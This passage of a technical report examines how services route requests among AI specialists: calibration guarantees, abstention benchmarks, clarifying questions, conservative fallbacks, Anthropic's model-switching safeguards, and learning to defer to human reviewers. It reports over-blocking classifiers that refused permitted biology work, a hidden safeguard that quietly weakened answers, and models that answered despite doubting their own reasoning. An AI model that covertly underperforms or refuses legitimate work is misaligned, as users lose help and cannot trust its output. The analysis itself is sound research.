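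In the July paper, Uddin and Bauer assumed instead that the error rate never rises as the threshold goes up. On their data, this held for 99.3% of steps on GSM8K and 99.8% on MMLU. Even if it held everywhere, thresholds just below the right one would still have extra chances to pass, so the true failure probability may be somewhat above 10%. A safer search starts with a strict threshold that has enough cases to pass, moves to lower ones, and stops at the first failure.

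### Evidence that a margin helps

A larger experiment gives better evidence that an operator needs a margin. In *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails*, Hu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) simulated operators choosing from a fixed menu of routers. Each operator had a maximum selective risk of 30%, 50% or 70% and a minimum coverage of 40% or 60%. The operator checked every router on an audit sample, deployed the cheapest one that seemed to meet both limits, and then measured that router on new requests. The researchers repeated this with 20 random splits of 19 task groups, 12 of them from MMLU.

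| How the operator chose | Found a router to deploy | Deployed routers that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest that seemed to pass | 91.8% | 32.2% |
| Passed by at least 5 points | 87.7% | 7.3% |
| Passed by at least 10 points | 86.3% | 1.8% |
| Formal test corrected for the number of routers | 78.4% | 0.1% |

Nearly a third of the routers chosen without a margin failed, partly because picking the cheapest one that passes favours routers that passed the audit by luck. More than half of the routers that failed broke only the coverage limit, meaning they held back more than the operator promised. Among routers that had learned to choose from the wording of the question, 334 of the 983 deployed without a margin also broke a limit.

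A fixed margin of 10 percentage points did almost as well as the formal test and let operators deploy more often, but it was usable only because the limits were so high. An operator who wants missed crises to make up less than 0.1% of routed requests can't subtract 10 points from that limit, and needs more data instead.

### How many labelled requests it takes

If none of n routed calibration requests is an error, the Clopper-Pearson bound is easy to work out. With a true error rate of a, the chance of seeing no errors would be (1 − a)ⁿ. The operator can be 90% confident that the true rate is below a once that chance is no more than 10%, which requires

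n ≥ ln 0.1 / ln(1 − a)

For a limit of 1%, this gives 230 requests. The number rises if the sample contains any errors.

| Limit | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 38 | 52 |
| 1% | 230 | 388 | 531 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 3,889 | 5,321 |

Only requests above the threshold count towards these totals. If the router chose a specialist for 36.7% of requests, as the gate did on GSM8K, the operator would have to label about 6,270 requests to get 2,302 that count.

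Even a good router can fail such a test. If its true error rate is 0.05%, half the 0.1% limit, it has only a 32% chance of handling 2,302 requests without an error. Extending the sample to 3,889 requests after seeing one error would give the router two chances to pass, and the confidence would fall below 90%. The operator should therefore decide the sample size and the permitted number of errors in advance.

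Limits on the most harmful errors are the hardest to certify because they must be the lowest. In the earlier matrix, a missed crisis has a loss of 100 units. If missed crises make up 0.1% of the adult specialist's requests, they add an average loss of 0.1 units per request. If the loss were 1,000 units instead, the limit would have to be 0.01% to keep the same average, and the operator would need 23,025 labelled requests without an error to certify it, about ten times as many as for the 0.1% limit.

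Labeling errors are also a problem, because a random sample of 2,302 requests to the health service would contain only about 12 crises, and one wrong label could change the result. The operator could instead collect crisis messages and measure how many the router misses. If it misses none of 22, the operator can be 90% confident that it misses fewer than 10%. If crises are 0.5% of traffic, missed crises would then be below 0.05% of all requests. But finding 22 crises would take about 4,400 randomly chosen messages. If clinicians write the messages instead, the guarantee applies only to messages like theirs, and real users may describe a crisis differently.

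### What RACER and CP-Router guarantee

Other routing methods guarantee different things. *RACER* lets a router pick several models for one request and combines their answers by voting or weighting. It limits the chance that none of the chosen models can answer correctly. If no model in the pool can, the correct choice is to abstain, which RACER represents as picking a "null" model. The routers RACER builds on predict each model's performance from the query alone, although Uddin and Bauer describe RACER as needing the models' outputs before it can route.

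RACER's guarantee covers the average over many calibrations, but an operator usually calibrates once. For continuous scores, the paper proves that the average risk is at most 2/(n + 1) below the limit, where n is now the number of calibration requests. Close to half of all calibrations could therefore leave the true risk a little above the limit. With a limit of 10% and 1,000 calibration requests, the true risk would typically be between about 9% and 11%. This weaker guarantee needs fewer calibration requests. With no errors, 99 are enough for a limit of 1%, whereas Uddin and Bauer's guarantee needs 230.

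Having a suitable specialist in the set is also not enough when norms conflict, because the service still has to choose which specialist's answer to give.

*CP-Router* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2025) chooses between an ordinary language model and a slower reasoning model. The ordinary model first assigns a probability to each option in a multiple-choice question. The router then discards options below a cut-off, chosen to keep the right answer at least, say, 90% of the time. If only one option remains, the ordinary model answers. Otherwise the question goes to the reasoning model.

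The 90% applies to all questions together, not specifically to those the ordinary model answers. If 50 of 100 questions end up with a single option, and all 10 sets that lack the right answer are among those 50, the ordinary model would be wrong on 20% of the questions it answers. CP-Router also chooses the percentage automatically, by looking for one that spreads out the sizes of the sets on the test questions, so the percentage isn't a limit on harm set by an operator.

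### Conformal Arbitrage

Of these methods, *Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) is the closest to choosing between a permissive and a cautious specialist. It pairs a Primary model, meant to be helpful or cheap, with a Guardian, which can be a more cautious model or a person. The Primary scores every possible answer. If the top answer leads all the others by more than a threshold λ, the system uses it. Otherwise, the Guardian chooses among the answers whose scores are within λ of the top.

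Suppose the Primary scores three answers 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. With λ = 0.2, the Primary acts alone. With λ = 0.4, the Guardian chooses between the first two. A larger λ therefore lets the Guardian decide more often and choose from more answers.

To set λ, the operator has both models score a few hundred calibration examples. The loss on each one is the gap between the Guardian's score for its favourite answer overall and its score for the best answer it would be allowed to choose. The method picks the smallest λ for which

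(n × average loss + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of examples, α is the limit on average loss and no single loss exceeds 1. The guarantee is an average, as in RACER, and is relative to the Guardian. If the Guardian gives a harmful answer the top score, choosing that answer adds nothing to the loss.

In a test on TruthfulQA, the Primary, GPT-4.1 nano, answered 55.9% of questions correctly on its own, and the Guardian, the larger GPT-4.1, answered 83.3%. When allowed to lose at most 10 percentage points of the Guardian's accuracy, the system scored 76.6%, used the Guardian for 62% of questions and cost about a third less than using the Guardian for every question. A router that chose at random with the same budget scored 3.1 points lower. When allowed to lose 25 points, however, the system scored 1.1 points lower than random choice. *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies*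 (2026) reports that a different method, which switches from a small Qwen3 model to a larger one, used 12% to 19% less computation than random choice for the same error rate.

A second test is more relevant to norms. Overman and Bayati took 3,552 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, each with two replies, and kept only cases where the more helpful reply was not the safer one. Human annotators had rated each reply's harm from 0 to 3. The Primary, GPT-4.1, scored helpfulness and was told to ignore safety. The Guardian was a rule that always picked the reply with the lower harm rating. The table shows how much more harmful the chosen replies were, on average, than the safer alternatives.

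| Limit on extra harm | Measured extra harm | More helpful reply chosen | Guardian used |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Primary alone) | 0.68 | 51.9% | 0% |
| 0.60 | 0.57 | 47.5% | 19.0% |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 32.5% | 71.7% |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | 21.4% | 91.8% |

The average extra harm stayed within every limit. At the strictest limit, the Guardian made nearly all the decisions, leaving few to the Primary. The test also let the Guardian read the human harm ratings directly. In a real service, it would have to judge the harm itself and would sometimes be wrong.

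Very different services can also have the same average of 0.10. One reply in ten might be one level more harmful than the alternative, or one in thirty might be three levels more harmful. An operator who cares mainly about the worst replies should give them a much larger loss, which again requires more data.

Both tests gave the models a fixed list of answers, and Overman and Bayati say that free text would need specially designed losses. The health service could avoid needing them by treating its four specialists as the list and handing over to the conservative default when the top two scores are close. In the earlier example, though, the router scored the clinician specialist at 83% and the adult specialist at 11% for the teenager's paracetamol question. The default would take over only if λ were at least 0.72, the gap between those scores, and it would then also answer many of the pharmacists'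 questions.

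## Choosing what happens instead: refuse, ask or use a conservative default

A threshold determines when the router doesn't choose a specialist, but the user still needs a response. Without handing the request to a person, the service can refuse, ask the user a question or answer with a conservative default. The best choice depends on how much harm it prevents, how much useful help it withholds and how long the user has to wait.

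### One request, three responses

Suppose the router can't tell which specialist should answer the question "How much paracetamol is dangerous?" The sender could be a distressed sixteen-year-old, a pharmacist with an overdose patient, or a parent reading a packet.

If the service refuses, the teenager doesn't get the toxic dose, but gets no help either and may look for the figure on a website where nobody will ask how they are. The pharmacist has to find the dose elsewhere while the patient waits. The refusal is instant, so the delay is the time each of them spends searching.

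If the service asks "Is this about a patient, or about you?", honest answers would send both the pharmacist and the teenager to the right specialist, and neither would lose any help. The question adds one exchange, which might take the pharmacist five seconds. But the teenager may give a false answer or close the app.

The conservative default immediately gives safe-use advice and emergency contacts but leaves out the toxic dose. This gives the parent most of what they wanted but the pharmacist very little. The teenager gets a number to call but isn't asked whether they are safe.

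For this request, the default is better than a bare refusal for all three people, because it withholds the same figure and gives more help. Refusing is better when the default answer could do harm. If someone's cat has swallowed a tablet, for example, safe-use advice meant for people could be dangerously wrong, so the service should decline and send the owner to a vet.

### Models that answer when a fact is missing

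An operator might hope to avoid this choice by relying on each specialist to detect when it lacks a necessary fact. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models do this. In one example, a dog's owner says a vet prescribed 5 mg/kg of prednisone and asks how much to give, without mentioning the dog's weight, which determines the dose.

The benchmark combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise or depend on recent events. Others are subjective, leave out context or don't make clear what the user wants. The researchers created some of the questions by deleting the background information from maths and science problems. They counted a reply as abstaining if it avoided a definite answer, for example by expressing uncertainty or pointing out what was missing. A language model judged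 the replies and was right on 88% of a sample that people had labelled.

The 20 models abstained almost every time they should have on one set of questions with no known answer, but almost never on MediQ, a medical dataset. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. Two models tuned for step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, and they often invented the missing details.

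They often expressed doubt in their written reasoning, then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found a similar pattern in reasoning models, whose internal states reflected whether a problem was solvable even when the models failed to abstain. A system prompt (standing instructions from the operator) that described when to hold back made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more, without adding many needless abstentions. Any operator can easily try this, though Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness.

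The models tested on AbstentionBench, such as GPT-4o and o1, are too old for their scores to describe current specialists. The benchmark also covers only questions that lack a definite answer, and the paracetamol question has one. A clinician specialist could pass every test and still tell the teenager the toxic dose, because the missing fact is about the person asking. The router, or a separate guard, therefore has to decide when to ask.

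### A guard trained to ask

Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, built a small guard model for AI agents. Before an agent acts, for example by changing a health record, the guard decides whether to execute the action, ask the user or refuse. They collected 9,203 such decisions from office software running on their own systems and from public benchmarks, and kept 1,436 for testing. Two language models labelled each decision, and the researchers settled disagreements and checked the whole test set. Asking was the right choice in 34% of the test cases.

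The table shows two opposite errors. The guard either lets the agent act when it should have asked, or asks about an action that was safe to execute.

| Guard | Acted when it should have asked | Asked when it should have acted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 80% | 7% | 45% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 76% | 16% | 41% |
| Ministral 3B | 56% | 14% | 52% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 16% | 81% | 36% |
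| GPT-5.5 | 27% | 8% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15% | 14% | 73% |
| Safety Sentry | 5% | 5% | 91% |

Chen and colleagues report that the small Llama, Gemma and Ministral models almost never chose to ask, but the even smaller Qwen model asked about most of the safe actions. Even the Llama model asked about 81% of safe actions on an email service that the researchers had kept out of Safety Sentry's training. An operator therefore can't assume a guard that asks too rarely on one service will do the same on another.

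Safety Sentry was trained on thousands of examples labelled under the same rules as the test, while the other models were given only written instructions. Some of its 18-point lead over Claude Opus 4.7 probably comes from this training on the labellers' conventions. On the email service, the lead shrank to 4.5 points.

The guard's design is useful for routers too. It gives a probability to each choice: p_E for executing, p_A for asking and p_R for refusing. If refusing has the highest probability, it refuses. Otherwise it computes

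q = p_E / (p_E + p_A)

and executes the action if q is at least a threshold τ. With probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, q is 62.5%, so the guard acts when τ is 0.5 and asks when τ is 0.68. Changing τ never turns a refusal into an action. A health service could likewise tune how often its router asks questions without letting through anything it would have refused. The threshold that best balanced the two errors ranged from 0.38 for a ticketing service to 0.78 for a password store.

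One of the paper's tests comes close to the problem of differing norms. It used actions whose correct label changed once the guard had the user's profile. For instance, a cautious user might want to confirm every irreversible change, while another might have approved routine ones in advance. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 72.5% without the profile to 56.5% with it, and GPT-5.5's fell from 69.6% to 52.2%. Safety Sentry's fell only from 88.4% to 87.0%. So even strong general models often failed to account properly for the user when judging an action. The profiles stated the deciding preference, whereas a router often has to infer who is asking.

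Safety Sentry added 1.57 seconds to each step, compared with 3.75 seconds for the agent itself. A guard that only labels actions safe or unsafe took 0.15 seconds. These times exclude the wait for the user's reply, which is likely to be the longest delay. Chen and colleagues cite older research on alarm fatigue, which warns that people who get too many confirmation requests start approving them without much thought.

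### When a question helps

A question works best when the user knows the answer and has no reason to hide it, and when the answer affects which specialist they get. "Is this for a person or an animal?" is a good question, but "How old are you?" is a poor one if a teenager knows that saying eighteen will unlock more information.

People in distress are a harder case because they may see a request to explain themselves as a test they must pass to get help. Neither AbstentionBench nor Safety Sentry involved distressed users or people with a reason to lie, so an operator would have to measure how often such people leave or give false answers when asked.

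The invented costs from the earlier crisis example show how honest the answers need to be. Suppose a question costs an ordinary user 0.5 units and a person in crisis 2 units. After an honest answer, the right specialist takes over at no further cost. But a share f of people in crisis give an answer that sends them to the adult specialist, which costs 100. If the chance of a crisis is p, the expected costs are:

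- Asking: 0.5(1 − p) + p(2 + 100f)
- Conservative default: 1 + 5p

Asking is cheaper when

f < 0.035 + 0.005/p

At p = 2%, asking is better unless more than 28.5% of people in crisis give a misleading answer. At p = 10% the limit is 8.5%, and at p = 30% it is about 5%. Asking is therefore most useful when a crisis is possible but unlikely, because the service can rely less on the user's answer as the signs of a crisis grow. The exact limits depend on the invented values for how bad each outcome is, but the limit falls as p rises whenever ordinary users mind the question less than a cautious answer.

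The operator can also limit what a user can get by answering falsely. The service could become more cautious on the basis of any answer, but require a verified licence before it states what dose is toxic. A teenager who replies "it's for a patient" would then still get the conservative default. So would a pharmacist who hadn't verified their licence, which is a reason to offer verification before anyone has an urgent question.

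The wording of the question also matters. "Has anyone taken more than the packet allows?" is about the situation instead of the person's identity. The pharmacist and the teenager could both answer it truthfully, and a "yes" from either means that someone needs urgent care. The default answer can end with this question, so that nobody has to reply before seeing the emergency contacts. For the health service, this is probably better than asking the question alone.

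### Stricter norms or less capability

A conservative default can have stricter norms, as the health service's default and ChatGPT's under-18 default do. It can also be a less capable model, which other services fall back on. Such a model couldn't complete a dangerous task well even if it didn't refuse.

The difference matters because the expected harm from a dangerous answer is roughly

chance that the model gives it × harm it makes possible

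Stricter norms reduce the first factor, and lower capability reduces the second. A less capable model doesn't make the paracetamol question safer, because the toxic dose is widely known and an old model can provide it as well as a new one. A weaker model may also be worse at detecting distress. ChatGPT does the opposite and sends some distressed users to a reasoning model.

A request for help designing a dangerous virus is different, because someone determined to get an answer can keep rewording the request until a model's norms fail. A less capable model can provide less useful help when that happens. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 could take over risky requests from Claude Fable 5 because Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete them.

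Norms and capability can also change independently. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes the underlying model as the most capable the company had trained, but reports that some of its replies about suicide and self-harm had become worse. Changes to the system prompt on Claude's website largely corrected this. An operator therefore can't assume that a more capable default model is safer for someone in crisis.

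### What makes Claude Fable 5 switch models

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is the main deployed example of falling back on a less capable model. Classifiers check requests for signs of misuse. When one detects a risky request, an older Opus model usually answers instead. Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus is "a far better experience than an outright refusal".

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* sets out the current rules, which also apply to Fable 5.1 and 5.2.

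| What the classifiers detect | What happens |
|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity, such as building malware | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Much of the biology that could serve good or harmful ends, such as virology, toxicology and drug design | Opus 5 answers |
| A narrow set of tasks in developing frontier language models, such as building distributed training infrastructure | Opus 5 answers |
| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | No model answers |

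At launch, Opus 4.8 was the only fallback model. It also took over requests that looked like distillation, in which someone uses a model's outputs to train a competing one. Anthropic now blocks outright any attempts to extract the model's reasoning. The newer Opus models also block these attempts, so rerouting them there would achieve little.

The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so text that the user never typed can cause a switch. The health service would face the same problem if a parent uploaded a medicine leaflet and its section on overdoses triggered the crisis route.

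### The broad setting at launch

Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the model could give someone developing a biological weapon help they couldn't find elsewhere. Dangerous requests can also look like ordinary research, such as growing live pathogens to make a vaccine. Developing a precise classifier first would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology.

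The company estimated at launch that the safeguards took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions. The share was far higher for some users. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Vals AI, an outside tester, found that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions when it had no fallback. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the system scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 55.56% when each block counted as a failure.

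This is a rare direct measure of how much help a default can preserve. For about 38 of every 100 questions, users would have got a correct answer from Opus 4.8 instead of no answer. Vals AI's overall index fell only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%, so an operator who looked at nothing else would have missed a severe loss for scientists. The scores don't measure how much misuse the safeguards prevented.

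Users quickly noticed the false positives. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that harmless requests triggered the safeguards, some sessions stopped mid-task, and the over-blocking became a running joke.

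### Hidden safeguards and an apology

One safeguard was at first invisible to users. According to the original system card, quoted in Willison (2026), Fable 5 would keep answering requests about developing frontier language models, but less effectively, without switching to another model or telling the user. The methods included changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activity and adding small sets of weights. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

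The company's safety argument for restricting these requests was that answering them could speed up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but it expected some developers to ignore the ban.

Anthropic gave a different reason for hiding the safeguard, in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). People can probe a visible safeguard to learn what triggers it, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. Anthropic believed a hidden one could be narrower, cause very few false positives and be ready sooner.

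Critics objected within hours of the release. Goldman quotes Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, who was appalled that he could lose access to leading models for his work without being told. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it would strengthen the claim that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while holding others back, which would increase its power. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, worried about researchers who use AI to study cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

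Anthropic intended the safeguard to leave the vast majority of AI research unaffected, so it may have affected few of the projects the critics had in mind. But users had no way to check, because a weakened answer looks much like an ordinary bad one. Anyone doing related work had reason to suspect the safeguard whenever a result was disappointing.

The company apologised the day after the release and admitted it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It began visibly sending flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and warned that users might see more false positives. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of restrictions.

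A health service could make the same mistake without weakening any model. If it silently sent a pharmacist to the teen specialist, the pharmacist might assume the vague reply was the best the service could do and never report the error.

### The August change

In August 2026, Anthropic cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. It rewrote the rules that define which requests the classifier should catch, consulted experts, produced new training examples and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 can now answer many more questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, and it gives clinicians more support. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback. The classifier also has a safety margin, so it blocks some requests that resemble dangerous ones but are very likely harmless.

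If the new classifier catches everything dangerous that the old one did, at least 85% of the earlier biology fallbacks were unnecessary. Anthropic reports that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but gives no miss rate. The 85% figure is therefore good evidence that users now get help they were previously denied, but it doesn't tell us much about whether the risk changed.

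The paracetamol question is both clinical and toxicological, and a pharmacist asking about an overdose needs both kinds of information. If the classifier treated the question as toxicology, Opus 5 would answer it. That might be fine for the pharmacist, but it wouldn't protect the teenager, since Opus 5 could state the toxic dose just as well.

### Notices, persistent switches and second blocks

When Fable 5 falls back to Opus in one of Anthropic's apps, the user sees a notice and a label on the answer showing which model wrote it. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. Switching back may cause another fallback because the original request is still in the conversation, so Anthropic suggests editing the request first. Users can also turn off automatic switching, so that a flagged request pauses the conversation instead.

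Developers who build on Fable 5 through its API have to set up the fallback themselves. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide published at launch, explains that every call needs the setting. If a retry button builds its own request and omits the setting, the user gets a refusal instead of an answer from Opus. After one fallback, later turns can go straight to Opus without a marker in the answer, so developers have to check the usage record to know which model replied.

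A classifier can also stop Fable 5 partway through an answer. The text already on the screen then stays, and Opus continues from it. This avoids wasting a long answer, but it would be dangerous in the health service, where the first sentence might contain the toxic dose. That service should finish its checks before it shows any text.

The fallback model has its own safeguards. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 can pass risky cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, and that Opus 5.5 can pass biology requests to Opus 5. If Opus 4.8 also blocks a request, the user can only edit it and try again. Organisations with a legitimate need can apply to verification programmes in cybersecurity or the life sciences for fewer restrictions.

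Anthropic charges for requests that its biology, distillation or frontier-development classifiers block before any answer appears. It does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and it reports the fewest false positives in these categories. Customers still pay when one of these classifiers blocks a harmless request.

The health service needs a final response that doesn't depend on any model, such as a fixed message with emergency contacts, because the default can itself refuse.

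### What carries over to differing norms

Fable 5's fallback guards against misuse. Its classifiers flag requests where a very capable answer could help someone harm other people, and a weaker model answers those requests instead. In the health service, the person most at risk is often the user, and the harm may come from a simple fact or a missed sign of distress. Fable 5's choice of a weaker model and its fallback rates therefore don't apply to the health service.

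Anthropic's experience with broad settings is more widely useful. A cautious launch let it release the model sooner but caused problems for scientists that didn't show in the overall averages. An operator adding a crisis route could also start with a broad setting, provided it measures the loss for each group of users and has a plan to narrow the route.

Persistent switches would help some users of the health service and harm others. A distressed teenager should probably stay with the crisis specialist even if the next message sounds calm. A pharmacist sent there by mistake would keep getting unsuitable answers, so a verified clinician needs an easy way to leave the crisis specialist.

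Notices can help here too, but they need different wording. Advice to edit the request and try again suits a biologist who hits a false positive, but a suicidal user could follow it to get a toxic dose. Telling someone they were flagged as suicidal might also upset them, and it would show them what to leave out next time. The notice could instead say that the answer leaves out some information and who can provide more, without revealing exactly what triggered it.

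### Choosing a response

The table assumes that the service has already checked for an immediate emergency.

| Situation | Response | What the operator should check |
|---|---|---|
| The router lacks a simple fact that the user has no reason to hide | Ask one question | Whether the answer would change the route |
| A crisis is possible but unlikely | Give the stricter default's answer and add a question about the situation | How often people leave or answer falsely |
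| There are strong signs of a crisis | Use the crisis specialist, without a routing question first | Whether calm users can get back to the right specialist |
| The user claims a role that would unlock risky information | Use the default with stricter norms until the user verifies the role | Whether professionals can verify before an emergency |
| An expert-level answer could help someone harm others | Use a less capable model and label its answer | Whether that model really can't complete the task |
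| Neither the specialists nor the default can handle the subject safely | Refuse and name a suitable service | Whether that service is available to the user |
| The default refuses or fails | Show a fixed message with emergency contacts | Whether the message appears when every model is down |

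## Handing uncertain requests to people

A router can also defer to a person, who reads the conversation and chooses a specialist or replies to the user directly. A person can do things the router can't, such as phoning a hospital to confirm that a pharmacist works there, or talking to a teenager until it is clear what is wrong. But reviewers are slow and expensive, and they make mistakes too. The router should send them the requests they are likely to handle better than any automatic response would, which aren't always the requests it classifies with the least confidence.

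### Deferring to someone who will do better

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) calls this approach learning to defer. Its example is a model that detects melanoma but often misses the kind without pigment. If the model deferred whenever it was unsure, it would pass all such cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the patient would be better off with the model's uncertain answer. Conversely, a fairly confident model should still defer on an illness the doctor knows very well.

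During training, the system counts the model's loss on the cases it keeps and the person's loss on the cases it passes on:

L = Σᵢ [(1 − sᵢ) × model's lossᵢ + sᵢ × person's lossᵢ]

Here sᵢ is 1 if the model defers case i and 0 if it doesn't. The older approach, which goes back to Chow's rule, charges the model a fixed penalty for every case it defers. Madras and colleagues prove that the two approaches are equivalent if the person's loss is the same on every case. Reviewers are better at some cases than others, so a model with a fixed penalty sends them some cases they will get wrong.

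The researchers tested the method on simulated decision-makers who had information the model lacked. One was accurate, one was strongly biased against a group, and one was inconsistent on some groups. Learning to defer could make the whole system more accurate and less biased, partly because the model kept more of the cases the simulated person handled badly. To use this method, a health service would need records of how well its reviewers handle different kinds of request.

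### Training a router to defer

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the best rule when every error costs the same. Applied to a router, it is to defer request x when

P(person is right | x) ≥ maxₖ P(specialist k is right | x)

To train a router to follow this rule, an engineer adds "defer" to its list of classes. Each training example needs the request, the right specialist and the specialist a reviewer chose. The loss on that example is

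−ln p(right specialist) − [reviewer was right] × ln p(defer)

The bracket equals 1 if the reviewer was right and 0 otherwise. The router therefore learns to pick the right specialist from every example, and also learns to defer from those the reviewer got right. If reviewers get 90% of similar requests right and the most likely specialist is right for 60% of them, the scores for deferring and for that specialist end up in a ratio of 90 to 60, and the router defers. Mozannar and Sontag prove that minimising this loss leads to the best rule, given enough data and a flexible enough model.

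A simpler method is to train the router as usual, estimate the reviewer's accuracy separately and compare it with the router's. Mozannar and Sontag show how this can fail with an example in which the person handles the larger of two groups of cases perfectly. A simple classifier trained on all the cases fits neither group well. If it is trained together with the deferral rule, it can leave the larger group to the person and concentrate on the smaller one. They expect joint training to help most when data or model capacity is limited. A health service that uses a large language model as its router has plenty of capacity but few examples of crises.

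### Choosing between reviewers

The health service's reviewers might include a pharmacist, a crisis counsellor and someone who works with teenagers. A router that defers must then choose among them, and it can misroute a request to a person just as it can to a specialist. If it sends the question from the pharmacist who has taken an overdose to the staff pharmacist, the staff pharmacist may reply with an accurate toxic dose.

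Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2022), in *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, extend the rule to this case. The system should pick the person most likely to be right, unless the model is more likely to be right than all of them. They found a weakness in the obvious extension of the training method, which gives each person a "defer" class in the same softmax. If tⱼ is the score for deferring to person j, the estimate of that person's accuracy is

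tⱼ / (1 − Σₖ tₖ)

where the sum covers all the reviewers. Suppose the pharmacist and the counsellor both score 0.3. Each has an estimated accuracy of 0.3/0.4, or 75%. If a training error raises the pharmacist's score to 0.4, the pharmacist's estimate becomes 133%, which is impossible, and the counsellor's rises to 100% although nothing about the counsellor has changed.

Verma and colleagues also tried a separate yes-or-no estimate for each reviewer, which in theory stops such errors from spreading. In experiments on galaxies, skin lesions and hate speech, each method had advantages. Theoretical guarantees are weaker for limited models, and *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that these training losses may fail to find a perfect division of cases even when the model could represent one. An operator should therefore check the estimates against each reviewer's record.

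### Evidence from breast screening

Researchers have used hundreds of thousands of mammograms to test ways of dividing work between AI and people. CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) learns when to accept an AI's reading of a scan and when to use the clinic's normal process. In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues compared it with the UK practice of having two people read each mammogram and settling any disagreements between them. CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% at the same false-negative rate and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. In tuberculosis screening, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for three of five commercial AI systems.

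Google DeepMind (2023) describes these settings as hypothetical. The UK mammograms came from a de-identified dataset, so the results can't show how radiologists would behave if a live system sent them only the difficult scans. Thresholds chosen on past scans can also fit new ones poorly. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested a Google system on 115,973 past mammograms and then ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect care. The new scans differed enough from the old ones that the thresholds needed recalibration.

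The German PRAIM study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), compared two groups of women in routine care. At least one radiologist used AI support to read the scans of 260,739 women, while the radiologists of the other 201,079 didn't use it. The AI tagged the least suspicious scans as normal. It also had a safety net, which showed no alerts while a radiologist read a scan. If the radiologist judged a scan normal but the AI found it highly suspicious, the safety net marked the area and prompted a second look.

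| Safety net in the AI group | Scans |
|---|---|
| AI found the scan highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist passed it and saw the alert | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled for more tests | 541 |
| Cancer confirmed | 204 |

Those 204 cancers were about 12% of all the cancers found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues believe radiologists would otherwise have missed them, but every scan had two readers, so the other reader might have caught some. Radiologists also rejected 1,156 alerts, and only a follow-up of two to three years can show how many of those women had cancer.

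Overall, the study found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and slightly fewer women needed more tests. These figures are adjusted because radiologists chose when to use the AI, and some used it mainly for scans it had already tagged as normal. Before the adjustment, the rates were 6.4 and 6.0, so the size of the benefit depends on how well the adjustment worked.

MASAI, a Swedish trial, avoided this problem by assigning women at random. According to Lund University, the trial's AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women. The main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two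 years of the last one.

| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance. The data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more, which is just inside the 20% increase the trial had set as its limit. But the AI-supported group had a clearly higher share of cancers caught by screening. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists also had 44% less reading to do.

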